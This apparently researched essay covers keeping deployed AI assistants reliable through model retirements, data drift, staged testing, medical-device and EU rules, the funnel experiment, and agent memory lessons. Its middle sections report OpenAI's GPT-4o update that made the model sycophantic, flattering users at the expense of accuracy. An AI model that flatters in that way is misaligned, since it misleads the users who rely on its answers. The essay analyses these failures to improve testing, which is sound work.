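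Pinned versions don't last long, either. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a public model is retired, and it generally sets the earliest retirement date about a year after release. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in the version's name. OpenAI has scheduled the 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5 to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to shut down after 29 months. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, but its schedule gives only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

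After the shutdown date, requests to the old model fail. OpenAI says it may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using an old model, and a company that runs an openly available model on its own machines can keep it as long as it likes. Most other companies can only postpone the change, so even those that want to leave their systems alone have to prepare for an update every year or two. Both suppliers advise customers to test the replacement on their own tasks before switching.

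### How an unchanged system becomes less suitable

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on what happens to a model that nobody updates. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* follows a model that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationwide. The researchers measured changes between 2016 and 2018 separately from those between 2019 and 2020, to distinguish gradual changes in care from the shock of the COVID-19 pandemic. *From model failure to system harm* summarises the study as finding that false alarms increased and that a smaller share of the patients the model flagged went on to have the predicted outcome.

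*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compares an unchanged model with retrained ones. The model predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017, then simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. Left unchanged, it was correct for 83.0% of patients, and most of the decline in its accuracy came between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every six months raised accuracy to 85.9%. Retraining every three months did no better, at 85.7%, which suggests that even a system that needs updates may not need them often.

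A model can also become less useful because people start using it differently. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, examined a model in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one real case. In February 2021 the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and the number rose to 136. Among the original group it was about 22. The shop would risk a similar problem if it began selling furniture and relied on its kitchen assistant to answer questions about it.

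A system left unchanged doesn't always get worse. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports no significant drift in a hospital's blood-test tool over a year, even though 328 of the patients had COVID-19 and none in the training data did. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites research by Vela and colleagues that found a decline in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but cautions against reading this as the share of medical tools that will get worse. A company can't assume either outcome, so it has to keep checking its system even if it doesn't plan to change it.

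### Working around known errors

If ten customers a month had the kettle owner's problem, an assistant left unchanged for a year would wrongly refuse 120 refunds, even without drift.

Supporters of fixed systems reply that people can work around an error once they know about it. The shop could use a notice beside the chat window to tell customers with faulty goods to email a manager. Players in Bansal and colleagues' game similarly learned to overrule Marvin. But Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, and players found out after every round whether they had been right to trust it. Someone who uses a coding assistant every day may learn its habits in a similar way. The kettle owner uses the shop's assistant once, and if she believes its refusal, she has no reason to look for a notice.

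The operator of an unchanged system can't warn people about errors that nobody has reported. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses software that clears X-rays without a radiologist looking at them. Hospitals can't depend on incident reports to find the software's mistakes, because people report few faults in medical devices. They also can't make the usual comparison between radiologists' readings, because no radiologist reads these X-rays. The paper suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software called normal.

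Documentation helps even less when an error causes serious harm. A manager can refund a kettle a week late, but a patient whose cancer the software missed may lose months of treatment. Even if the hospital knows that the software sometimes misses small tumours, staff can't tell which of the X-rays it marked normal contain one without reading them all, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

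## The case for testing each change in stages

Supporters of staged testing want to fix a system's errors without giving every user a fix before anyone knows whether it works. They collect complaints, group them by cause, propose a change and release it to more people only as evidence for it grows. Some bad changes will still get through, but supporters hope somebody will notice them before they reach many users.

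In May 2025, after the faulty GPT-4o update, OpenAI described how it checked candidate updates. It scored each candidate on fixed sets of test cases (offline evaluation), ran safety evaluations and had its own experts talk to the candidate. It then gave the candidate to a small number of users in an A/B test. Other developers also replay past conversations or run a candidate without showing users its output. The kitchen shop's refund problem is simple enough to follow through every stage.

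### Diagnosis and two possible fixes

Suppose the shop has about 300 conversations a week. In one month it receives 24 complaints about refunds, and an employee reads the conversation behind each. Six customers are waiting for a slow bank, which no change to the assistant would fix. Eight broke their purchases or tired of them and dislike the policy. The other ten, including the kettle owner, had products that failed in normal use after day 30. The employee traces these ten complaints to the system prompt, which explains the 30-day rule for returns but never mentions the one-year guarantee.

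This takes her a day. Diagnosis can take much longer when the fault lies in the software around the model, as Anthropic found with the Claude Code bug. It also starts with customers who complained, so it can't show how many others believed a wrong refusal and gave up.

The employee drafts two possible additions to the prompt. Under both, the assistant allows refunds for products that fail within a year but refuses a customer who says he dropped his toaster. They differ on customers who don't say what happened. Under the narrow fix, the assistant asks how the product failed and passes doubtful cases to a colleague. Under the broad fix, it treats a product as faulty unless the customer mentions an accident, which has the advantage of sparing honest customers a question.

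### Tests that customers don't see

For the offline evaluation, the employee writes 40 short cases with correct answers and runs each one several times on the incumbent and on both fixes. It takes an afternoon. Both fixes get all 40 right. A test like this catches any regression that somebody has thought of, and it is quick enough to repeat after every edit. It misses the problem with the broad fix because the employee had to decide the right answer for each case, so she included how the product broke, which real customers often leave out.

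OpenAI used offline evaluations to score models on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. It also tested many small training adjustments separately before combining them into one candidate. Each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of accuracy. The combined candidate therefore needs its own tests, even if each change has passed separately.

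On the third day the employee replays 200 past refund conversations, giving each version the customer's messages up to the point where the assistant made its decision. Customers describe two problems at once, misremember dates and call a blender a mixer, so this is a harder test than her tidy cases. The broad fix approves 31 refunds that the current version refused. Two colleagues spend the day reading them and can't tell how many are valid, because the current version refused as soon as it had the date, without asking what had happened. The narrow fix does ask, but the old conversations don't include the customer's answer.

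On the fourth day, the two colleagues spend an afternoon pretending to be customers. One plays the man with the dropped toaster, who wants his money back and writes only that the toaster has stopped working. With the broad fix, the assistant apologises and refunds him. With the narrow fix, it asks what happened, he admits that the toaster fell off the worktop, and it refuses the refund. He could have got a refund under the narrow fix by lying, but under the broad fix he didn't need to. The shop drops the broad fix before it reaches any customer.

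Hands-on sessions can expose this kind of fault because the tester responds to what the candidate said. OpenAI calls its sessions "vibe checks" and uses them to look for problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. The testers are experienced model designers who bring judgement and taste. But a few people can hold only a few dozen conversations in an afternoon, and staff who know how a product should work don't always use it as customers do. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to add an "alpha" phase in some cases, in which interested users would try a candidate before launch and give feedback directly. Volunteers would bring more varied requests, though they may also be more forgiving than other users.

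A company also has to decide which results can stop a release. OpenAI's safety evaluations could stop one, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. It has since committed to treating such behaviour as a reason not to release, even when the evidence is people's impressions and the metrics look good. The shop might decide to reject a fix over a single refund for a dropped toaster but not over a clumsy apology.

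The narrow fix can now run alongside the current version in what engineers often call a shadow deployment. The candidate receives a copy of each live message and writes a reply, which the software stores without sending. Its mistakes don't affect customers, provided the engineers have also disconnected it from the payment system. The trial shows how well the candidate handles this month's questions, how long it takes to reply and whether it crashes. It might also include the customer with a gift and no order number, a case missing from the old conversations.

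This trial uses twice the computing and takes time. About five customers a week ask the shop for a refund on something that stopped working after day 30, so it takes two weeks to see ten of them. The trial also shares a weakness with replay, because the customer is replying to the incumbent. Once the two versions' replies differ, the rest of the conversation no longer fits the candidate. In all ten cases, the shop learns that the narrow fix would have asked a question, but not what it would have done with the answer.

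### Tests that reach customers

An A/B test removes that weakness because some customers talk to the candidate. Assigning customers at random makes the comparison fair, since a holiday sale or a bad batch of kettles affects both groups. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

If nobody had caught the broad fix and the shop had compared both fixes in an A/B test, the broad one would probably have looked better. A customer who gets a refund for a toaster he dropped is happy with the result, and he doesn't have to answer awkward questions. The broad fix would also have raised the refund bill, but the shop expects any working fix to do that. The GPT-4o update likewise seemed popular with the users who tried it in OpenAI's A/B test.

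The shop also has too few customers to learn much this way. Even if it gives the candidate to half of them, only ten people whose product failed after day 30 will reach the candidate in four weeks, which is too few to detect anything but a severe problem.

In a gradual rollout, a developer gives the change to a small share of users, waits, and then widens the share. How long to wait depends partly on how rare a fault might be. If a fault affects a proportion p of conversations, the chance of it happening at least once in n conversations is

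1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in a fraction p of conversations, a developer needs about 3/p conversations. For a fault in one conversation in 100, that is 300 conversations, or a week at the shop with every customer on the new version. For a fault in one in 10,000, it is 30,000 conversations, or about two years. A service with ten million conversations a day would reach 30,000 in around seven hours with 1% of its traffic on the new version. These figures assume that somebody recognises the fault the first time it happens.

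The wait also has to be long enough for the harm to show. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update to everyone over two days, too quickly for the problem to become clear. At the shop, evidence against the broad fix would appear about two weeks after a refund, when warehouse staff unpacked the returned toaster and found a dent in it. A wait of three weeks would catch this, unlike one of three days. A slower fault, such as customers telling each other what to write to get a refund, could take longer to appear than the shop is likely to wait.

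If the change turns out badly, the developer can roll it back, which takes minutes for the shop's prompt and took about a day for GPT-4o. A rollback stops new harm but doesn't recover money already paid. It also brings back the old behavior, so the next kettle owner gets a refusal again. The developer can roll back only if the old version still runs, and can do it faster if the staff have agreed beforehand on what would justify it.

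The full sequence takes the shop nearly ten weeks: four days of testing among staff, two weeks of running unseen, four weeks of A/B testing and three weeks of waiting after the release to everyone. A shop this size would do better to skip the A/B experiment and release the change to half its customers as the first step of the rollout.

### Urgent repairs

Ten weeks is a long time to keep refusing valid claims. If ten customers a month have the kettle owner's problem, about six would be wrongly refused before the A/B test began and another five during it. No one would accept such a delay if the fault endangered people, and critics of staged testing can fairly ask what users gain from a careful process while they wait for it to finish.

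One answer is to make a temporary fix at once and test the permanent one properly. OpenAI's stopgap prompt for GPT-4o was one such temporary fix. The shop could add a line telling the assistant to send every request about a product that broke after day 30 to a colleague, who can handle the five that arrive each week. Because the assistant would neither pay nor refuse anybody, the line can't do much damage if the employee has misunderstood the problem. The hasty rule that refunds everyone whose product has stopped working is just as quick to write but much riskier.

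If a shop's assistant were giving dangerous advice about wiring an oven, the shop might not have time to write a good replacement. It could instead switch off answers about wiring and display a phone number.

A temporary fix is untested and can cause a new fault, as xAI's quick changes to Grok's instructions did. Temporary fixes also tend to stay, because once the complaints stop, nobody hurries to finish the real repair. They complicate the later comparison too. If the shop tests its narrow fix against an assistant that passes every late claim to a colleague, the narrow fix may well look worse, because the colleague rarely makes mistakes. The employee should decide in advance which version to compare the narrow fix with, and set an end date for the temporary line.

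Some changes can skip most of the stages because they affect so few people. A correction to one person's stored details can take effect at once, while a refund rule for every customer needs more care. Microsoft's *Update and adapt cautiously* (2021), part of its guidance for designers of AI products, recommends limiting disruptive changes and considering how large and how fast an update is. It also advises designers to study how a change might get in users' way and to avoid new errors on tasks the system already did well. But in a related design pattern, Microsoft also warns against updating too slowly. Someone who tells an assistant her name expects it to know the name immediately, and if the change is gradual, she can't tell whether it has learned anything.

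### Recidiviz's four phases

Small organisations can use stages too. Recidiviz, a nonprofit that makes software for prisons and for probation and parole services, has a tool that transcribes officers' meetings and picks out the important information. A mistake in the notes could lead to someone losing a place on a programme or even affect their liberty. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes how Recidiviz releases the tool in four phases. Officers and case managers serving as "trusted testers" use it in their work and report problems, and trained Recidiviz staff review what it writes.

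| Phase | Trusted testers | Review by people | Limit on meetings per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | All outputs, within two business days | 20 |
| Limited, unsupervised | Up to 5 | All outputs, with automated review alongside | 50 |
| Capped, unsupervised | Up to 10, with their full caseloads | 10% of outputs, including all that the system flags | 200 |
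| General availability | Up to 20 | A statistically meaningful sample, with automated review of everything | None |

The limits keep the reading manageable. At full volume, the reviewers read 20 outputs a week in the first phase and 50 in the second. In the third phase, they read 10% of 200, or about 20, although ten times as many meetings now depend on the tool as at the start. A second language model reviews the rest. The human reviews from the early phases are used as examples to train that model and check its judgement. When Recidiviz changes something that affects the notes, it runs the same test on the old and new versions and uses this model to evaluate the difference.

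Recidiviz grades errors by the harm they could cause. An output is BAD if it could lead officials to take the wrong action, for instance by recording that a client uses drugs when he said he doesn't. It is PARTIAL if it causes trouble without that danger, such as giving a task to the wrong person, and GOOD if its faults are no worse than a human notetaker's. This is more useful than a single accuracy figure, because a tool could be right 98% of the time and still be unacceptable if the remaining 2% sent people back to prison.

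To enter the next phase, the tool must keep its rates of BAD and PARTIAL outputs below limits that get stricter with each phase. Inagaki says advancing "isn't a judgment call". A sustained rise in errors sends the tool back a phase, which reduces the number of people it can harm while staff investigate and may avoid a full rollback. People keep reviewing the tool after general release, partly because its underlying models can change unpredictably.

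Inagaki doesn't publish the limits, the error rates or the length of each phase, so the account shows how a small organisation can arrange staged testing but not how well it works. The weekly limits also restrict what the first phase can find. At 20 meetings a week, an error that occurs in one meeting in 300 would take 15 weeks to appear, on average. Fixed limits can stop a release only over errors that reviewers recognise, which is presumably why people keep checking a sample of the outputs that the automated reviewer has passed as GOOD.

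### Change control plans for medical devices

The kitchen shop can decide for itself how much to test, but makers of medical software in the United States have to satisfy the FDA. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency introduced the predetermined change control plan in a 2019 proposal to approve some changes in advance.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explain how it will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. If it accepts the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application for each. In effect, the FDA approves the test before the manufacturer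 runs it. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application.

The plans can be ambitious. Clarius OB AI is a program that takes measurements from ultrasound images to estimate a fetus's age and weight. According to the paper *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the manufacturer's plan listed four modifications, including a change to the model's architecture, and gave a reason, a testing method and an impact assessment for each.

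*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how a manufacturer updated its Fibresolve software under a plan. Fibresolve helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to reach the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). The developers tested it on patients whose data they hadn't used in training, and checked that it did no worse than the previous version in particular subgroups.

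Using the original targets is a sensible precaution because small losses could add up if each version only had to come close to the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) demonstrated this danger in simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

Few manufacturers have these plans, though. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%), and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. Patryk Dabek and colleagues looked at 2023 to 2025 and also found that most manufacturers of AI devices don't use the plans, which they called a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*. More devices may have plans in future, because the FDA's priorities for 2026 include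 finishing similar guidance for medical devices in general, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

The plans are of limited use for responding to complaints. A manufacturer can write a plan for retraining its model on next year's scans, which it knows are coming, but it can't easily write one for a fault that nobody has discovered. If the shop's assistant were a medical device, a change made in response to the kettle owner's complaint might well require a new submission.

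### Systems that keep learning under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction between planned and unplanned changes. The provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device, must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat it after any "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives an exception in paragraph 4 for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

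*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, concludes that the exception can cover a system that learns from its users. The changes must stay within the limits the provider set in its risk assessment. A hiring tool that updated itself every few hours, as Composer does, could therefore use the exception only if its provider could say beforehand how much the updates might change it.

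Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects older applicants, for example, might then learn from a workforce with hardly any older people. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible, and take measures against any that remain.

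The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left both of these paragraphs unchanged, according to the text on EUR-Lex, its official law database. The amendment postpones many of the high-risk rules, including Article 15, until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It doesn't postpone Article 43, which applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. However, the requirements that a conformity assessment checks are postponed, so the exception for learning systems will probably matter little until they apply.

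The amended Act also gives companies a reason not to change old systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions", for which high-risk systems have a separate, regulated route. CERRE points out that developers routinely run A/B tests, sending some users to a new version, or offer selected customers a private preview, and that the Act doesn't make clear how the exemption applies to these trials. Applying the full obligations to every outside trial would give companies a reason to test less on real users, but exempting all such trials would weaken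 the Act.

An update can also pass every test and cause harm elsewhere. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first program's provider retrains it on newer patients, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But its risk scores no longer mean quite what they did when the alarm program's provider ran its tests, so the alarms may become less reliable even though the alarm program has not changed. The retraining would probably not count as a substantial modification, and the alarm program's provider might not know about it. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still working on guidelines on when an update counts as a substantial modification.

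## Does correcting every complaint make a system erratic?

Ten weeks is a long time to spend on one refund rule, and an impatient shop owner might suggest changing the assistant after every complaint instead. If a change went too far, the next customer would complain and the shop could change it back, so the mistakes should cancel out over time. Factory managers have long argued about whether mistakes corrected this way do cancel out, and the best-known demonstration uses a funnel and a marble.

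### Deming's funnel

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised manufacturers, used the demonstration to show how managers make a steady process worse by adjusting it. He credited the idea to Lloyd S. Nelson of the Nashua Corporation. In *Tampering Dynamics*, Georgantzas and Orsini describe a stand that holds a funnel above a sheet of gridded paper with a target at its centre. An operator drops a marble through the funnel and marks where it stops. Even with the funnel aimed exactly at the target, the marble usually stops a little to one side. The operator then follows one of four rules.

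| After each drop, the operator | Where the marbles end up |
|---|---|
| Leaves the funnel aimed at the target | Scattered around the target, with the smallest variance |
| Moves the funnel from its present position to cancel the last miss | Scattered around the target, with twice the variance |
| Moves the funnel from the target to cancel the last miss | Swinging from side to side, further each time |
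| Places the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped | Wandering further and further from the target |

The second rule doubles the variance, which here is the average of the squared misses. If the funnel is aimed correctly and a marble stops two centimetres to the right by chance, the operator moves the funnel two centimetres to the left. The next marble then scatters around a point two centimetres left of the target. Each miss is now the new marble's random error minus the last marble's. If the random error of a single drop has variance s², the difference between the errors of two independent drops has variance 2s². The typical miss grows by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

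Deming called this "tampering", by which he meant reacting to ordinary random variation as if it had a special cause. Georgantzas and Orsini give the example of a conference room where someone arrives from the hallway, feels hot and turns the thermostat down. Someone else comes in later, feels cold and turns it up. By the end of the day, they have made the temperature vary more than it would have if nobody had touched the thermostat.

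The alternative to tampering is to find out why the results vary. The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* describes a trial in which volunteers fired a catapult at a target. Their results varied most when they made whatever adjustments they thought necessary. The team then stopped the catapult from moving during launches and had everyone hold and release it the same way, which reduced the variation significantly. The kitchen shop's employee also looked for a cause, by reading the conversations behind the complaints, and found that the prompt never mentioned the guarantee.

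The funnel experiment is a poor guide to some processes, though. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, accepted that active control can increase variance but argued that this seldom happens in the continuous process industries, where engineers had used it for decades with excellent results. In Deming's experiment, the target stays fixed and the funnel moves only when someone moves it, so there is nothing to correct. An industrial process can drift from its target, and so can an AI system when its users' needs change.

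### How much of each complaint to correct

A simple model can include both random complaints and changing needs. Suppose that the only thing customers complain about is the length of the assistant's replies. Let e be the gap between the current length and the length that customers need. Each complaint reports e plus some noise, because one customer is in a hurry and another has misread the answer. The noise averages zero and has variance s². After each complaint, the shop corrects a fraction k of the gap that the customer reported. Customers' needs then drift by a random step with variance q. The next gap is therefore

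e<sub>next</sub> = e − k(e + noise) + drift = (1 − k)e − k × noise + drift

Multiplying a random quantity by a number multiplies its variance by the square of that number. Once the system has settled down, the variance of e, written V, is the same before and after each step, so

V = (1 − k)²V + k²s² + q

and solving for V gives

V = (k²s² + q) / (k(2 − k))

If one unit is 20 words, with s² = 1 and q = 0.01, then a typical complaint is wrong by 20 words and the ideal length drifts by about two words between complaints.

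| Share of the reported gap corrected (k) | Variance of the gap (V) | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.01 | 20 words |
| 50% | 0.35 | 12 words |
| 10% | 0.105 | 6 words |
| 1% | 0.51 | 14 words |

With full correction, each update sets the length to whatever the last customer asked for, so the setting is about as inaccurate as a single complaint. With 1% corrections, the shop filters out nearly all the noise but can't keep up with the drift. The best correction is about 9.5% of each reported gap (k ≈ 0.095).

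If the shop never corrects the length, V grows by 0.01 with every step and passes 1 after 100 steps. If the assistant starts at the right length, then for the first 100 complaints, or about four months at 24 complaints a month, leaving it alone is better than correcting it fully each time. Leaving it alone is better than making 10% corrections for only about the first ten complaints.

The formula also reproduces Deming's result. With no drift and full correction, the variance of the funnel's aim, V, equals s². The marble's scatter adds another s², for a total of 2s². An operator who corrected only a tenth of each miss would raise the total variance by about 5%. The doubling comes from the size of the corrections, and small corrections do little harm even when the process needs none.

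The best fraction depends on how the drift compares with the noise. If q were 1 instead of 0.01, the best k would be about 0.62, and full correction (V = 2) would beat 10% corrections (V = 5.3). If complaints contained no noise, full correction would be best. The kettle owner's complaint is close to this case once the employee has compared the conversation with the guarantee. Investigating complaints before acting on them lowers s², so the shop can fully correct genuine faults without reacting to customers who simply dislike the policy.

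Under full correction, a typical update changes the length of replies by about 28 words. If the noise and drift follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the updates reverse the direction of the previous one. With 10% corrections, about half still do, but a typical update changes the length by only two words. A count of reversals should therefore account for their size, because otherwise careful tuning looks almost as erratic as tampering.

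A developer rarely knows s² or q in advance. For medical software, Feng proposes a method that learns from monitoring data how readily to approve updates. The method can also abstain, making no prediction and taking a fixed penalty, much as the shop's assistant can pass a doubtful claim to a colleague. In simulations and tests on real data, it approved good updates quickly while conditions were stable, and became more cautious and abstained more often when conditions changed severely.

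That seems to contradict the formula, in which faster drift calls for larger corrections, but the two rely on different evidence. Feng's method evaluates a candidate by how it performed on earlier patients, who become a worse guide as conditions change. In the one-number model, every complaint is about the system as it is now.

### Complaints that arrive late

Real complaints often describe an older version. Suppose the shop makes full corrections and there is no noise or drift, but each correction responds to the gap one step earlier. The next gap is then the current gap minus the previous one. If replies start 20 words too long and the first correction has not yet arrived, the gap runs

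1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, …

and repeats forever. At the third step the length is exactly right, but the shop is still working through a complaint about the old length, so it cuts another 20 words. Replies are now too short, and the shop takes two more steps to bring them back. Every customer reported the problem accurately, and the length never settles.

Smaller corrections mostly solve this problem. With k = 0.1 and the same delay, the gap falls slowly (1, 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.71, 0.63) and doesn't overshoot. With the original noise and drift added back, the variance is about 0.116, compared with 0.105 without the delay. At k = 0.5 the delay raises the variance from 0.35 to 0.62, and at k = 1 it makes the variance grow without limit.

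The other solution is to use fresher feedback, which is why Cursor trains Composer on data from the current version. A shop with less traffic than Cursor can record which version each customer used. If a complaint is about a fault that an update has since corrected, the employee can apologise to the customer without changing the assistant.

### Averaging complaints

Averaging also reduces noise. If n complaints contain independent errors, each with variance s², the sum of the errors has variance ns². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which leaves s²/n. Averaging a hundred independent complaints therefore cuts the variance to a hundredth and the typical error to a tenth, from 20 words to two.

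A company that receives 100 complaints between updates can make much larger corrections. In the example, full correction then gives V = 0.02, and the best k rises to about 0.62. The kitchen shop has to wait for its complaints, and customers' needs drift in the meantime. If it collects ten complaints and then corrects the average gap in full, the variance averages about 0.18 between updates, compared with about 0.84 if it waits for 100. Both are higher than the variance from correcting 10% after every complaint, but updating after every tenth complaint leaves the shop with only a tenth as many candidates to test, which may justify the extra error.

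Dividing by n works only if the errors are independent. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) warns about this in systems where agents turn records of their own work into memories for later use. Several agents can report the same thing because they copied it from one source or because the same prompt led them to it. The claim may also be out of date, or true only in a narrower set of cases. Complaints from customers who have all read the same angry post are not independent either.

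If the errors in any two complaints have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.2, averaging a hundred complaints gives a variance of 0.208s², about the same as averaging five independent ones. More complaints can't reduce the variance below 0.2s².

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that complaints are right on average, but people who complain aren't a random sample of users. Suppose that customers who dislike long replies complain and those who like them don't. The complainers might ask, on average, for replies to be 20 words shorter even though the current length suits customers as a whole. Averaging more complaints won't reveal the mistake. Any positive k will eventually move the length to what the complainers want, and a smaller k only makes this take longer.

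The model also assumes that the shop can change reply length without affecting other behaviours, so the best value of k for length doesn't account for side effects. In a language model, changing one behaviour often alters others. An instruction to keep replies short might lead the assistant to stop asking how a product broke, and the shop would again refund toasters that customers had dropped.

The shop can limit the situations in which a refund rule applies, though it can't apply the rule at a tenth of its strength. There is experimental evidence on how much limiting a rule's scope helps.

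### Lessons drawn from single episodes

An agent that stores a lesson after every task, like those in the simulated bank, corrects itself after every result. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, began with a preliminary study of what these lessons do. After each task, an agent wrote a rule, reminder or correction in its own words. The researchers compared the agent with and without the lesson on four groups of cases:

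- the original task, with small variations
- different tasks that called for the same behaviour
- tasks that looked similar but called for different behaviour
- tasks the agent had already solved

Many lessons improved tasks that called for the same behaviour but worsened look-alike tasks that called for different behaviour. Broad lessons with no stated conditions did much more damage than specific ones, both to look-alikes and to tasks the agent had previously solved. Errors could build up as the agent stored more lessons, especially if it selected them only by whether they improved the task they came from. The shop would make the same mistake if it tested its generous refund rule only on the kettle owner's conversation.

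Tang and colleagues then took lessons that were both useful and harmful, looked at where each lesson had failed, and added a condition to narrow it. Many of the narrower lessons kept much of their benefit and did less harm.

In later experiments, an agent working with simulated everyday apps learned to edit the existing calendar event, rather than create a new one, whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". This rule raised the agent's average score by 10.4 percentage points on the tasks it was meant for, but lowered scores on previously solved tasks by an average of 2.7 points. It also failed 3 of 16 cases that the researchers' system had selected to reveal where the rule was applied too broadly. It misfired, for instance, when a user wanted to add a second event or change only a reminder.

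The system narrowed the lesson so that it applied only when a request explicitly asked to change an event's time and exactly one event matched. This cut the gain by about a quarter, to 7.6 points, but removed most of the measured harm. Failures on the 16 look-alike cases fell from 3 to 0, and the damage to solved tasks fell to 0.8 points. Sixteen cases is a small sample, however, and a lesson that failed on one look-alike in six would still pass all 16 about 5% of the time.

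The researchers built this into a method that tries each lesson temporarily and stores it only if it helps enough, fails few of the cases chosen to break it and does little damage to performance on tasks already solved. In one run, the method stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that helped enough but failed too many of the cases chosen to break them, 22.8% on average, compared with 1.3% for the stored lessons. An agent that kept every lesson that helped enough would have stored about as many risky lessons as safe ones.

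Removing the cases chosen to break a lesson raised the share of stored lessons that later proved harmful from 3.6% to 10.6%. Storing every lesson worked at first, but as the memory grew, the agent's success rate levelled off and then fell. An especially cautious version did little harm but also improved much less.

These results come from tasks where a program can usually check the outcome, such as whether the calendar contains the right event. When Tang and colleagues let a language model judge the lessons instead, the share of harmful lessons rose to 9.4%. A developer who receives complaints about an assistant's tone has no program to check whether a reply is friendly enough.

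### GPT-5's change of manner

TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025) describes many complaints on Reddit and elsewhere after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users found the new model's answers shorter and less engaging, and some suspected OpenAI of cutting costs. They also complained that the model was slower and that paying customers could send fewer prompts, neither of which a friendlier tone would fix.

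On 15 August, about a week after the release, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced a change to ChatGPT that would reach users over the next day. According to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI to rollout a friendlier ChatGPT-5 personality with subtle phrases* (2025), the chatbot would add phrases such as "Good question". Altman wrote that the "real solution" was to let users customise ChatGPT's style much more.

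OpenAI changed the model's manner again in later versions. GPT-5.1, released in November, was more conversational and offered eight preset personalities, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after "code red" Google threat alert*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 is here and all about being a better thinker* describes GPT-5.1 as an attempt to restore the charm that many people found lacking in GPT-5. In December, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025) described GPT-5.2 Instant, the version for everyday use, as keeping GPT-5.1's warmer tone.

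In March 2026 OpenAI announced another change, intended to reduce unnecessary caveats, dead ends and "overly declarative phrasing" (*GPT‑5.3 Instant*, 2026). The company said the update directly reflected user feedback, and that benchmarks don't always capture problems of tone and conversational flow.

OpenAI arguably over-corrected. In April 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. By August users were calling GPT-4o's successor cold, and within days OpenAI responded by adding small compliments. Many of the complaints came from people reading one another's posts, so they were probably far from independent. ChatGPT's manner went from too warm to too cold and back towards warm, a pattern that would suggest tampering in the funnel experiment.

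But GPT-5 was a new model that differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and its cooler manner may not have been a reaction to the flattery. None of the announcements from August onwards describes an update that undid an earlier one. OpenAI made the tone warmer in August and again in November, then kept it in December. The March changes dealt with different faults, and removing a needless caveat doesn't make an assistant colder.

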